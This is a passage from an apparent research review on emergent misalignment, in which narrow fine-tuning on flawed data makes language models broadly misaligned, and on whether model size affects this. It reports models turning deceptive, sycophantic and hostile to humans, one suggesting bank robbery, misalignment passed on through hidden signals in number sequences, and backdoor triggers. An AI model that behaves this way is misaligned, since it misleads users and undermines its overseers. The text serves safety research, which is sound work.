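A comparison of model sizes should hold the data, the learning rate and the length of training fixed if these can all change how broadly the effects of narrow training spread. Domingues and colleagues gave eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters the same training and tested them on EMERGE, their benchmark of eight kinds of misbehaviour. They found no clear relationship between size and emergent misalignment.

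### Eight models and thirteen datasets

The researchers chose the newest dense chat model, as of September 2026, from each of four families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They added two older Qwen models and two older Gemma models to compare sizes within a family. They left out mixture-of-experts models because LoRA changes an expert block differently from a dense one.

One of the thirteen datasets contains insecure code. Eight contain wrong answers or bad advice, on mathematics, science, medicine, law, finance, education, careers and cars. The other four contain objectionable political opinions, openly malicious answers, invented facts and flattery. Each model was trained once on each dataset, for a single pass, using rank-32 LoRA and a learning rate of 0.00001. This produced 104 fine-tuned models, each with a control trained on sound answers.

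The test has 3,202 prompts, about 400 for each behaviour, and the models answered each open-ended prompt ten times. Two other models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers, and both sets of scores put the eight models in the same order. The researchers removed every test prompt on a subject that appeared in even one training example, which left only about half of the prompts for the three most varied datasets. They left a behaviour out of the average if fewer than 100 of its prompts remained.

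EMERGE expresses each change as a share of the room left for a behaviour to get worse. Gemma-3-12B gave deceptive answers 40.1 per cent of the time before training and, averaged over the datasets, 75.4 per cent afterwards:

$$\Delta_{\text{deception}}=\frac{0.754-0.401}{1-0.401}=\frac{0.353}{0.599}\approx 0.59$$

(Domingues and colleagues put the lowest starting rate for deception at 46 per cent in their text, but their table of starting rates lists about 40 for both Gemma-3 models.)

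The table below orders the models by size. Susceptibility is the average of these shifts over all behaviours and datasets. The capability column combines tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following.

| Model | Parameters | Released | Susceptibility | Change in capability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4B | March 2025 | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
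| Qwen3-8B | 8B | April 2025 | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12B | March 2025 | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14B | December 2025 | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | August 2026 | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | April 2026 | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | April 2025 | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | December 2024 | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |

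A rank correlation measures how well the order by size matches the order by susceptibility. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 94}{8\times 63}\approx -0.12$$

A value of 1 would mean susceptibility always rises with size, and −1 that it always falls. Ranking the models by the average rise in percentage points gives the same order, so the −0.12 does not depend on the headroom formula.

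The comparisons within families also show little effect of size. Gemma-3 scored 0.217 at 4 billion parameters and 0.220 at 12 billion, while Qwen3 scored 0.236 at 8 billion and 0.197 at 32 billion. The breadth of the effect hardly changed either. Training shifted six behaviours by at least 0.10 in each Gemma-3 model, seven in the smaller Qwen3 model and six in the larger. With a threshold of 0.05, the larger model in each family had one more affected behaviour than the smaller.

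### How firm the result is

Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate trend. A 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.65, and the sign of the correlation depends on which models the calculation includes. The correlation is exactly zero without Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.26 without both Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B.

Both of those models' results are open to question. Qwen3.8-27B gave misaligned answers 13.5 per cent of the time before training and 13.7 per cent after it. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which LoRA left untouched. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training therefore influenced this model less than the others. They confirmed that the matrices LoRA added were active and that training had converged, so a simple software fault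 is unlikely.

A separate check suggests that neither model learned much of the behaviour it was trained on. Two of the datasets train behaviours that EMERGE also measures, hallucination and sycophancy. After training on invented facts, hallucination shifted by 0.48 to 0.995 in the six other models, but by 0.010 in Gemma-4-31B and not at all in Qwen3.8-27B. After training on flattery, sycophancy shifted by at least 0.22 in the other six, 0.053 in Gemma-4-31B and −0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The check used only 23 questions for one behaviour and 71 for the other, all on subjects missing from the training data, so the two models may have learned the behaviours only for the subjects they trained on. Still, if a model barely learned the behaviour it was trained on, its low score is weak evidence of how far it would generalise a behaviour it had learned. Gemma-4-31B did become more deceptive, so training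 changed it in some way.

Ministral-3-14B, at the other extreme, lost 6.7 points of capability. A weaker model makes more factual mistakes, some of which count as hallucination or deception, but this probably explains only a small part of Ministral's score. Across the fine-tuned models, changes in capability correlated only weakly with these shifts (−0.27 at most), and Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much capability but was less than half as susceptible. Ministral was also the only model with a badly affected control. It shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.09. This was the least closely matched control, because the secure-code data share fewer than 5 per cent of their prompts with the insecure-code data.

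Using a single random seed affects the averages less than the individual results, because each model's score combines thirteen training runs. Suppose chance typically moves one run's result by 0.10. The average of thirteen runs would then move by about 0.10/√13, or 0.028, and the difference between two such averages by 0.039. The gap between the two Qwen3 models is also 0.039, so chance alone could explain it. The published confidence intervals for those two models do not overlap, but they reflect only the choice of test prompts, not differences between training runs. The much larger gaps at the top and bottom of the ranking are less likely to be due to chance. The ranking barely changed when the researchers removed any one dataset, or when they tried fifteen combinations of thresholds for coherence and misalignment.

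### Below 70 billion parameters and above 200 billion

EMERGE stops at 70 billion parameters, so a trend that depends on models above 200 billion could exist without appearing in it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, the correlation with size among models below 200 billion parameters was weak and could easily have arisen by chance. The two studies therefore agree fairly well where they overlap. EMERGE also excludes mixture-of-experts models, the design used by the largest open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, so including larger models of that kind would have meant changing the architecture as well as the size.

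Craig Dickson's earlier comparison of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters also found no increase in misalignment with size. Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models in that study tended to be less misaligned, with a correlation of 0.63 and a p-value of 0.07. The study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect that strong, so it is weak evidence that size protects a model against misalignment.

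EMERGE conflicts with the idea that models need about 200 billion parameters to become consistently misaligned. Ministral-3-14B shifted strongly on seven of the eight behaviours. Llama-3.3-70B had the second-highest susceptibility, although Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no effect when they trained it on insecure code. That dataset is only one of EMERGE's thirteen, so training a model on one kind of flawed data can miss a vulnerability that appears with a wider selection.

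The disagreement about Qwen3 is harder to explain by the range of model sizes tested. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's account of the study of bad medical advice, about 42 per cent of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned, compared with between 0 and 9 per cent of Qwen3-8B's. EMERGE found the 8-billion-parameter model slightly more susceptible. It averages over thirteen datasets, asks different questions and switches off the models' reasoning mode, and any of these choices could account for the reversal. Size may matter for some kinds of training data and not for others, in which case averaging over many datasets would partly hide its effect.

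### What a single misalignment rate leaves out

Most of the studies that found a size trend relied on one overall rate or score, often from the eight standard questions, and a few questions can heavily influence that figure. In Schreiber and Goldstein's test of GPT-4o, training on insecure code lowered the alignment score more than training on secure code. The gap was 32 points when they asked the model for a wish, 30 points when they asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and 2 points when a user said she had had enough of her husband. The wish and ruler questions account for 60 per cent of the total gap over the eight. A study using these questions could therefore show a broad increase in misalignment with size even if only the larger models' answers about power were worse.

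EMERGE also put the eight standard questions to all 104 fine-tuned models to measure how much information such a rate loses. The resulting rate explained 76 to 79 per cent of the variation in hostility towards humans, hallucination and abusive content, but only 43 per cent of the variation in sycophancy and 28 per cent in deception. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, and the largest difference was usually in deception. Asking 56 questions instead of eight reduced the unexplained variation in the full profiles only slightly, from 40.5 to 35.8 per cent.

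A single rate can also rank datasets wrongly. Models trained on flattery gave misaligned answers to 17 per cent of the standard questions, and models trained on bad financial advice did so for 18 per cent. But the flattery data had more than twice the effect of the financial data when averaged over EMERGE's behaviours.

The overall rate still had a rank correlation of 0.84 with EMERGE's average, because the eight behaviours tend to rise together. Domingues and colleagues calculated that the shifts contain 1.63 independent patterns, on a scale from 1 (all eight behaviours always move together) to 8 (they move independently). Models therefore differ mostly in the strength of the effect and less in which behaviours it reaches. A study of breadth has to measure these smaller differences, and deception contributes most to them.

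### Equal training and unequal learning

Models trained on the same data for the same number of steps can still learn different amounts, which matters because misalignment tends to rise as training loss falls. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on risky financial advice, the correlation between final loss and alignment score was 0.83 on 24 standard questions, 0.84 on 320 questions about harm and 0.51 on 200 ordinary user questions.

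In most of their experiments, which also covered other datasets and two other models, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the fall in loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small and a large model both follow the rule

$$\text{alignment score}=90+40\ln(\text{loss})$$

After 300 steps, the small model reaches a loss of 0.8, which gives a score of 81. The large model learns faster and reaches a loss of 0.6, for a score of 70. A study that stopped both at 300 steps would find the large model more misaligned, even though the two would score the same at the same loss.

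Apparent exceptions, in which one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than another, came largely from tests with few questions. The largest such advantage was 14 points on 24 of the questions about harm, but only 1.5 points on all 320. This evidence is of limited use for comparing model sizes because the main analysis follows a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the runs differed in learning rate as well as in how much they learned.

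Loss is also hard to compare between models. A larger model usually predicts the training answers better before fine-tuning begins, so it may need to learn less to reach the same loss. Model families also split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. It is easier to compare performance on new examples of the narrow task, such as how often each model answers coding requests with insecure code.

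### Other differences that can look like an effect of size

Using the same learning rate for every model, as in EMERGE, may suit some sizes better than others, but choosing a rate for each model means that the rate changes along with size. Other training settings can also differ. To produce emergent misalignment, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models with 7 to 20 billion parameters for two epochs (passes through the data) with five random seeds. It trained 70-billion-parameter models for seven epochs with one seed, using learning rates chosen to keep training stable. These choices are sensible for producing misaligned models, but a comparison between the two groups would mix the effect of size with the effects of these training differences.

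Studies that seem to use the same LoRA settings may also train with different strength. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses the same rank and scaling setting as EMERGE, but a learning rate ten times as high. LoRA's scaling constant, γ, is computed from a setting called α, and the same α can give different values of γ. With α = 64 and rank 32, the conventional formula, α/r, gives γ = 2, while EMERGE's formula, α/√r, gives 11.3. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) tested Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and concluded that LoRA needs high learning rates only when α is too low. According to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), the best learning rate falls with the square root of the rank in some LoRA setups and stays constant in others.

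The rank can affect misalignment more directly. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. After low-rank LoRA training, 3.4 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. They argue that adopting a generally harmful character is a shortcut to predicting the flawed code, and that a model with enough trainable parameters does not need this shortcut. However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced misaligned answers about 24 per cent of the time, and some of the results come from a single training run. If low rank does encourage misalignment from insecure code, using the same rank at every size could make larger models look more susceptible, because the rank is smaller relative to their width. EMERGE used a fixed rank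 and still found no upward trend with size.

Excluding incoherent answers could have the opposite effect. EMERGE, like most studies, calculates misalignment only among coherent answers. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's models, 6.6 per cent of coherent answers were misaligned, but only 4.8 per cent of all answers were.

In EMERGE, the smaller model in each family lost more coherence. If nearly all answers were coherent before training and coherence fell equally for all eight behaviours, a rough calculation suggests that misbehaviour as a share of all answers would have risen by about 8 points in Qwen3-8B and 11 in Qwen3-32B, and by about 9 in Gemma-3-4B and 11 in Gemma-3-12B. The larger model would then be slightly worse in both families. Neither counting all answers nor counting only coherent ones is clearly right, because nobody knows how the models would have behaved if they had stayed coherent.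 Domingues and colleagues repeated their analysis using only prompts scorable both before and after training, and the results hardly changed. This rules out a distortion from losing whole prompts, but the repeated analysis still leaves out incoherent answers to the remaining prompts.

Model generation is the hardest of these differences to control for with existing data. The two newest models in EMERGE are the least susceptible, and both are fairly large. Better safety training, a new architecture or a poor fit with the training recipe could each explain their low susceptibility. Age alone does not explain it, because Ministral-3-14B is the most susceptible model even though it is newer than five of the others.

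### A comparison that would isolate size

A clean experiment would start with a purpose-built family of dense models in at least five sizes between a few billion and several hundred billion parameters. They would all share the same architecture, pretraining text and safety training. Pretraining every model on the same amount of text would leave the small ones closer to their storage limit, so the researchers would also need a second set trained on equal amounts of text per parameter. If both sets showed the same trend, closeness to that limit could not be the cause.

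The researchers would then train each model on several flawed datasets and their matched controls. The controls' sound answers should be as long as the flawed ones, because in *An Emergent Mirage* longer safe answers were largely responsible for an apparent recovery from misalignment. The main runs would use full fine-tuning. Any LoRA runs would raise the rank in proportion to the model's width, for example from 32 at a width of 4,096 to 64 at a width of 8,192, so that LoRA adds the same fraction of parameters to each model. The researchers would choose each model's learning rate using only the sound data, so that they could not tune it, even unintentionally, to produce the trend they expected. They would then repeat the experiment at half and double that rate.

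The most important step would be to save many checkpoints and compare models that have learned the narrow task equally well. For models trained on insecure code, this could mean comparing them when they write insecure code for 50, 80 and 95 per cent of new requests. A second comparison, at equal numbers of training steps, would show what happens when a developer uses the same training recipe for every model size.

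Researchers running the test would report each behaviour separately, along with the shares of incoherent answers and refusals. The test should also include prompts at many distances from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that misbehaviour was most common on prompts whose internal representations in the original model lay closest to the centre of the training data. The rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. The rate at which misbehaviour falls with distance therefore measures breadth directly. Because representations differ between models, the test would also need to group the prompts by subject, in the same way for every model.

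To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ between two model sizes, an experiment needs about 16σ²/δ² training runs of each size, where σ is the standard deviation across runs of the same size. If σ is 0.05, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 16 runs per size, and detecting one of 0.025 takes 64.

If larger models apply the lesson to more behaviours and more distant prompts than smaller models that have learned it equally well, size itself is probably the cause. If the difference appears only when the models are trained for the same number of steps, it arises because larger models learn the lesson faster, and training them for fewer steps should remove the difference.

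## Why scale could affect the kinds of side effect differently

Forgetting tends to fall with model size, while some experiments find that larger models spread a narrow lesson more widely. These results are compatible if prompts can overlap inside a network for two different reasons. A network that stores a great many things in limited space will store some unrelated ones in similar directions by accident. It may also use the same feature on two prompts because they have something in common, for example that someone is asking for advice. The proposed reconciliation combines two claims:

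- Larger models have less accidental overlap between unrelated tasks.
- Larger models represent more abstract features, which related tasks share.

If both claims are true, accidental interference falls as models grow, while meaningful generalization can widen. The evidence is fairly good for the claim about accidental overlap but weaker for the claim about shared features, and any effect of size on emergent misalignment depends mostly on the claim about shared features.

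### A toy model of overlap

Suppose that the gradient for the training task and the gradient for a behaviour on another prompt both have length 1. Each has a part along a shared direction f and a part along a random direction of its own, n or n′, at right angles to f:

$$g=\sqrt{s}\,f+\sqrt{1-s}\;n,\qquad g'=\sqrt{s}\,f+\sqrt{1-s}\;n'$$

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how much the two have in common. The inner product, which determines the side effect, is then

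$$\langle g,g'\rangle = s+(1-s)\,\langle n,n'\rangle$$

Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so the random part is typically about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. It can be positive or negative. The shared part, s, does not depend on the number of dimensions. In the table, s is 0 for an unrelated prompt and 0.05 for a related one.

| | 100 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
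|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap with an unrelated prompt | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Typical overlap with a related prompt | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Chance that the overlap with a related prompt is negative | about 30% | almost zero |

In the larger space, training disturbs unrelated prompts a tenth as much. It still affects related prompts by the same amount on average, and now almost always in the same direction.

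A long training run would not average out the accidental part, because the examples of a narrow task are similar and push the parameters in much the same direction.

Less accidental overlap makes the lesson spread more reliably to related prompts, but not more widely, because the average overlap with those prompts is 0.05 in both spaces. The lesson would spread further in the larger model only if s were larger there, or were above zero for more pairs of prompts.

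### Real gradients are not random

Two random gradients in a model with a billion parameters would have a cosine similarity of about 0.00003, but in a real Llama model of that size, gradients for different wordings of the same prompt averaged 0.54. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* also found high cosine similarities between the weight changes that different harmful datasets produce.

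The 1/√d rule is more plausible for the vectors that a network uses to represent features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies networks with more features than dimensions, whose feature vectors therefore cannot all be at right angles. In a network of width m, the typical overlap between two such vectors is about 1/√m if they are spread out evenly and there are not too many of them. The most orderly arrangements can hold about m²/2 vectors, or 8.4 million at a width of 4,096, before some overlaps have to be larger. A bigger model could therefore lose part of its advantage if it also learns many more features.

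Squaring the typical overlap gives 1/m, so if overlaps cause most of a model's error, its loss should fall in proportion to 1/m. Across open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the supporting measurements come only from the final layer, which turns activations into token probabilities, so they do not show that overlap causes the loss throughout the network.

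If the rule holds, accidental overlap falls slowly as models get wider. Llama-3.1-70B has a width of 8,192, only twice that of Llama-3.1-8B, so the typical overlap would fall from 0.016 to 0.011. Reducing the overlap tenfold would require a network 100 times as wide, with about 10,000 times as many parameters in each layer. Still, the predicted decrease is consistent with the image models whose feature vectors overlapped less at larger sizes, and with the language models in which ordinary text disturbed a rare task less as size increased.

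Some overlap is neither random nor obviously meaningful. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences could make a model misaligned if the sequences were written by a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. This could happen even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The numbers had a consistent effect, although a reader would see nothing harmful in them. The toy model doesn't obviously account for this kind of overlap.

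### Whether larger models share more features

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gave an early sign that larger models draw more on training texts with related meaning and less on texts with matching words. Influence functions estimate how much each training text contributed to a model's output. One test used a conversation in which an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion, the most influential texts shared few words with it but dealt with related ideas.

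The influence of a training text z on an output z′ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

where 𝓛 is the loss. Without H⁻¹, which corrects for the curvature of the loss, this is an inner product of two gradients, so the 2023 result bears directly on shared overlap. But a high score does not prove that two texts share the feature a researcher has in mind. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical construction or fact. They then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The top-ranked texts were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact itself. Some of the abstract similarity in the 52-billion-parameter model could likewise come from features that merely occur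 together.

More recent studies look at features directly, often using *sparse autoencoders*, which break down a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them to compare two hidden triggers, one linked to French and one to German. In a 1-billion-parameter model, none of the 10 layers compared had a feature that reliably detected both triggers, while 13 of 27 layers did in an 8-billion-parameter model. The result depends on a single cut-off for "reliably", and part of the difference could come from the autoencoders, since each model needs its own.

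The study closest to the toy model is *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), which compares Serbian text written in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. In larger Gemma models, representations of unrelated sentences were less similar, and representations of the same content in different scripts were more similar. This fits the reconciliation, which requires accidental overlap to fall and shared overlap to grow with scale. However, representations of paraphrases within one script were slightly less similar in larger models, possibly because these models have finer-grained features, which would separate some related prompts instead of joining them.

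Other results show no such pattern. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared feature overlap in Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The overlap between random pairs of sentences was nearly identical at all three sizes, as was the general pattern of overlap between related sentences. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared how models handle subject-verb agreement in different languages. Similarity between languages rose with size in some model families, but levelled off or hardly changed in others.

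Most of this evidence concerns languages and scripts. Emergent misalignment would require a different kind of shared feature, one that links insecure code to marriage advice. Three accounts of it describe what that link might be.

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the link inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of the model. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on incorrect answers, then ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.

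A feature could become more active as a result of misalignment without causing it. The researchers therefore took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and *steered* the model with each one, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token. They limited the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. Adding the ten features with the strongest control over misalignment to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

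In ordinary text, the most powerful of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting this feature almost eliminated misalignment after training on insecure code, but was less effective after training on bad legal information.

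Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. A villain is more likely than an honest mechanic to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening the model's feature for a villain makes the bad training answers more probable and lowers the loss. The same feature then affects answers on other subjects. When the researchers asked a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car advice how to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

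A model could in principle learn to give bad advice only about cars. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that training can reach this narrow solution if it includes a KL penalty. But the generally misaligned solution had a lower loss and was more robust to small disturbances, which would explain why ordinary training tends to find it.

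The effect is also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Health advice could hardly repair a coding habit, so the two kinds of training must affect something in common. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) identified part of this as a feature associated with the usual helpful assistant, which training on bad advice had weakened. Restoring the feature brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every model tested.

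This account doesn't clearly imply that a larger model would have broader or narrower side effects. A larger model might have a more general villain feature that affects its behavior in more situations, so the effects of bad training would spread further. Or it might have separate features for a careless programmer, a joker and a saboteur, and training on insecure code might strengthen only the careless programmer feature. Wang and colleagues studied these features only in GPT-4o.

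### Inferring an intention behind the data

Betley and colleagues proposed that models respond to the intention the training data seem to reveal. This would explain why insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment when users had asked for it. In their supplementary note, they describe inferring malice and applying it elsewhere as relatively advanced reasoning that would be "extremely surprising in weak models".

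The prediction follows from the steps the inference requires. The model has to recognize the flaw in the code, notice that the user neither wanted it nor was warned about it, and connect this with harmful intent in general. The training data look like ordinary code to a model that cannot recognize the flaw.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, combine this idea with personas. They treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. In the simplest version, a model weighs up a malicious character against a conscientious one. If the malicious character is r times as likely to have written each example, then n independent examples change the odds by

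$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times r^{\,n}$$

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and the dataset has 6,000 examples. A model has a higher r the better it recognizes the flaws.

| r | Change in the odds | Probability of the malicious character |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 | none | 0.1% |
| 1.0005 | × 20 | 2% |
| 1.0010 | × 400 | 29% |
| 1.0020 | × 160,000 | 99% |

If fine-tuning does something like this calculation, a small improvement in recognizing flaws could produce a large jump in misalignment, which might look like a size threshold. But fine-tuning does not literally perform the calculation, and thousands of similar examples are not independent evidence.

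The same reasoning explains why one method of preventing emergent misalignment works. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and left it out afterwards. This almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. With that instruction, bad answers are evidence only that the assistant follows instructions, so r is close to 1.

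Intention does not fully explain inoculation, because some later prompts can bring the misalignment back, including ones that seem to mean the opposite of the training instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to bring it back produced activations close to those of the training context. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the text alone did.

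If the side effects are limited mainly by a model's ability to recognize harm, size should matter most when the flaws are subtle, because even a weak model can recognize blatant harm. Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit this prediction only partly. Reckless medical advice misaligned even their smallest model, while insecure code had little effect on it. But misalignment rose more regularly with size after the medical training than after the code training. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment in GPT-4o after training on subtle errors than on obvious ones. Repeating that comparison at several model sizes would test the prediction directly.

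Researchers could also measure recognition directly before narrow training by asking each model whether an example contains a flaw and whether its author probably meant harm. If the answers predicted later misalignment better than parameter count did, that would be good evidence for the account.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from similar examples. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any narrow training, they measured how far the model's activations on each prompt were from the average for the training prompts, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score the harmfulness of its answers.

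After fine-tuning, harmfulness fell with distance (the average rank correlation was −0.73). Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the distant prompts were not simply harder to answer badly. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations before narrow training could predict its alignment scores on different prompts afterwards.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable the effect is for any single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. In three of the four datasets, all but insecure code, open-ended prompts were closer to the training data. Such prompts also leave more room for a harmful answer, which could explain part of the correlation.

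An experiment on format gives stronger evidence because it changed the training data directly. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular opinions about music and other matters of taste as code, with functions that returned the advice or opinions. They also rewrote insecure code as answers to people seeking advice. The code versions caused 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average, although their content was the same. Betley and colleagues had seen a similar effect after training GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model told to be evil. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts.

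Distance is less useful for predicting the effects of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to a question could change the average harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance hardly predicted these changes. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. Harmfulness therefore depends on where a prompt lies relative to the training data as well as on its distance from that data.

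### The case against a general evil persona

Earlier work found that different harmful datasets shift a model's activations in nearly the same direction, as would be expected if they all strengthened the same persona. Li and colleagues found that this holds mainly for datasets with a similar format. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction for bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction for bad financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction for insecure code. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing the medical direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 per cent.

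Li and colleagues also compared emergent misalignment with a persona created by prompting. On a broader set of 2,000 user prompts, harmfulness fell with distance in four models fine-tuned on insecure code, with an average correlation of −0.75. The average was −0.08 when they told the original models to be evil, and 0.43 when they instead showed those models eight examples of evil answers. They conclude that fine-tuning does not switch a model to a generally evil persona.

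The correlation averaged −0.08 but varied widely between models: it was 0.69 in Gemma-3-27B and −0.66 in Olmo-3.1-32B. In Olmo, harmfulness under the evil instruction fell with distance, as it did after fine-tuning, so the contrast between fine-tuning and prompting does not hold for every model.

A defender of the persona account can also point out that an instruction to be evil applies to every prompt, while fine-tuning may teach a model to adopt the persona mainly in situations like those in the training data. A prompt's distance from the training data would then determine whether the persona appears, and the model would behave according to the persona when it does. This would explain why training on insecure code can lead a model to talk of enslaving humans, which similarity to insecure code alone does not explain.

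The failure of directions to transfer is weaker evidence against the persona account than it seems, because Wang and colleagues never claimed that one feature explains every case. They found that obvious errors strengthened features for sarcasm, subtle errors strengthened a feature for understatement, and insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern. Two datasets can strengthen different mixtures of persona features and so shift activations in different directions. But if every dataset has its own mixture, the persona account predicts less unless researchers can specify in advance which mixture a new dataset will strengthen.

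The steering experiments are the best evidence for the persona account, because changing a feature also changed misalignment. Li and colleagues' results are better evidence about which prompts the training will affect. The two studies also used different models, so the persona could be more general in GPT-4o than in models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. The reconciliation would predict this, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

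### Predictions about size

| Account | Expected effect of greater size | Measurements so far |
|---|---|---|
| Persona features (Wang and colleagues) | Wider if persona features become more general, narrower if they become more specific | Features studied in GPT-4o only |
| Inferred intention (Betley and colleagues) | Stronger, especially when flaws are subtle | Misalignment compared across sizes, with mixed results; recognition of intent not measured |
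| Distance (Li and colleagues) | Wider if unrelated prompts move closer to the training data, narrower if they move away | Models of several sizes tested, no size trend reported |

Only the inferred-intention account clearly predicts more misalignment in more capable models. Because this prediction is about capability rather than size, a small recent model might be more susceptible than a large old one. Marks and colleagues list the effect of scale on their own model as an open question.

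The distance account may be the easiest to test, because researchers can measure the relevant distances before any narrow training. They could run the same training and test prompts through every model in a family and measure how similar the prompts' activations are at each size. If unrelated prompts were further from insecure code in larger models, then under this account misalignment should be narrower in those models, which researchers could check by fine-tuning them. Raw distances may not be comparable between models, so researchers would need to measure them relative to the typical distance between random prompts in the same model.

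The reconciliation as a whole is harder to refute, because it predicts only that generalization *can* widen with size. If a study finds no effect of size, the larger models may not have had more features shared between the training data and the test prompts. In the Gemma-3 and Qwen3 families, for example, emergent misalignment was about as broad in the larger model as in the smaller one, but nobody measured whether the larger models had more of these shared features.

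A decisive test would measure gradient overlap and behaviour together, in models that differ only in size and have learned the narrow task equally well. If the reconciliation is right, larger models should show less overlap with unrelated tasks and less forgetting. Their overlap with prompts that share an abstract feature should hold steady or rise, and so should the breadth of the side effect. The reconciliation would be wrong if overlap with the feature-sharing prompts rose clearly while breadth stayed the same or shrank, or if breadth grew without any rise in that overlap. Researchers could then test the cause by using steering to suppress the shared features in the largest model. If the side effect remained as broad, something other than those features must have produced it.

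## What models of different sizes learn from RL on narrow tasks

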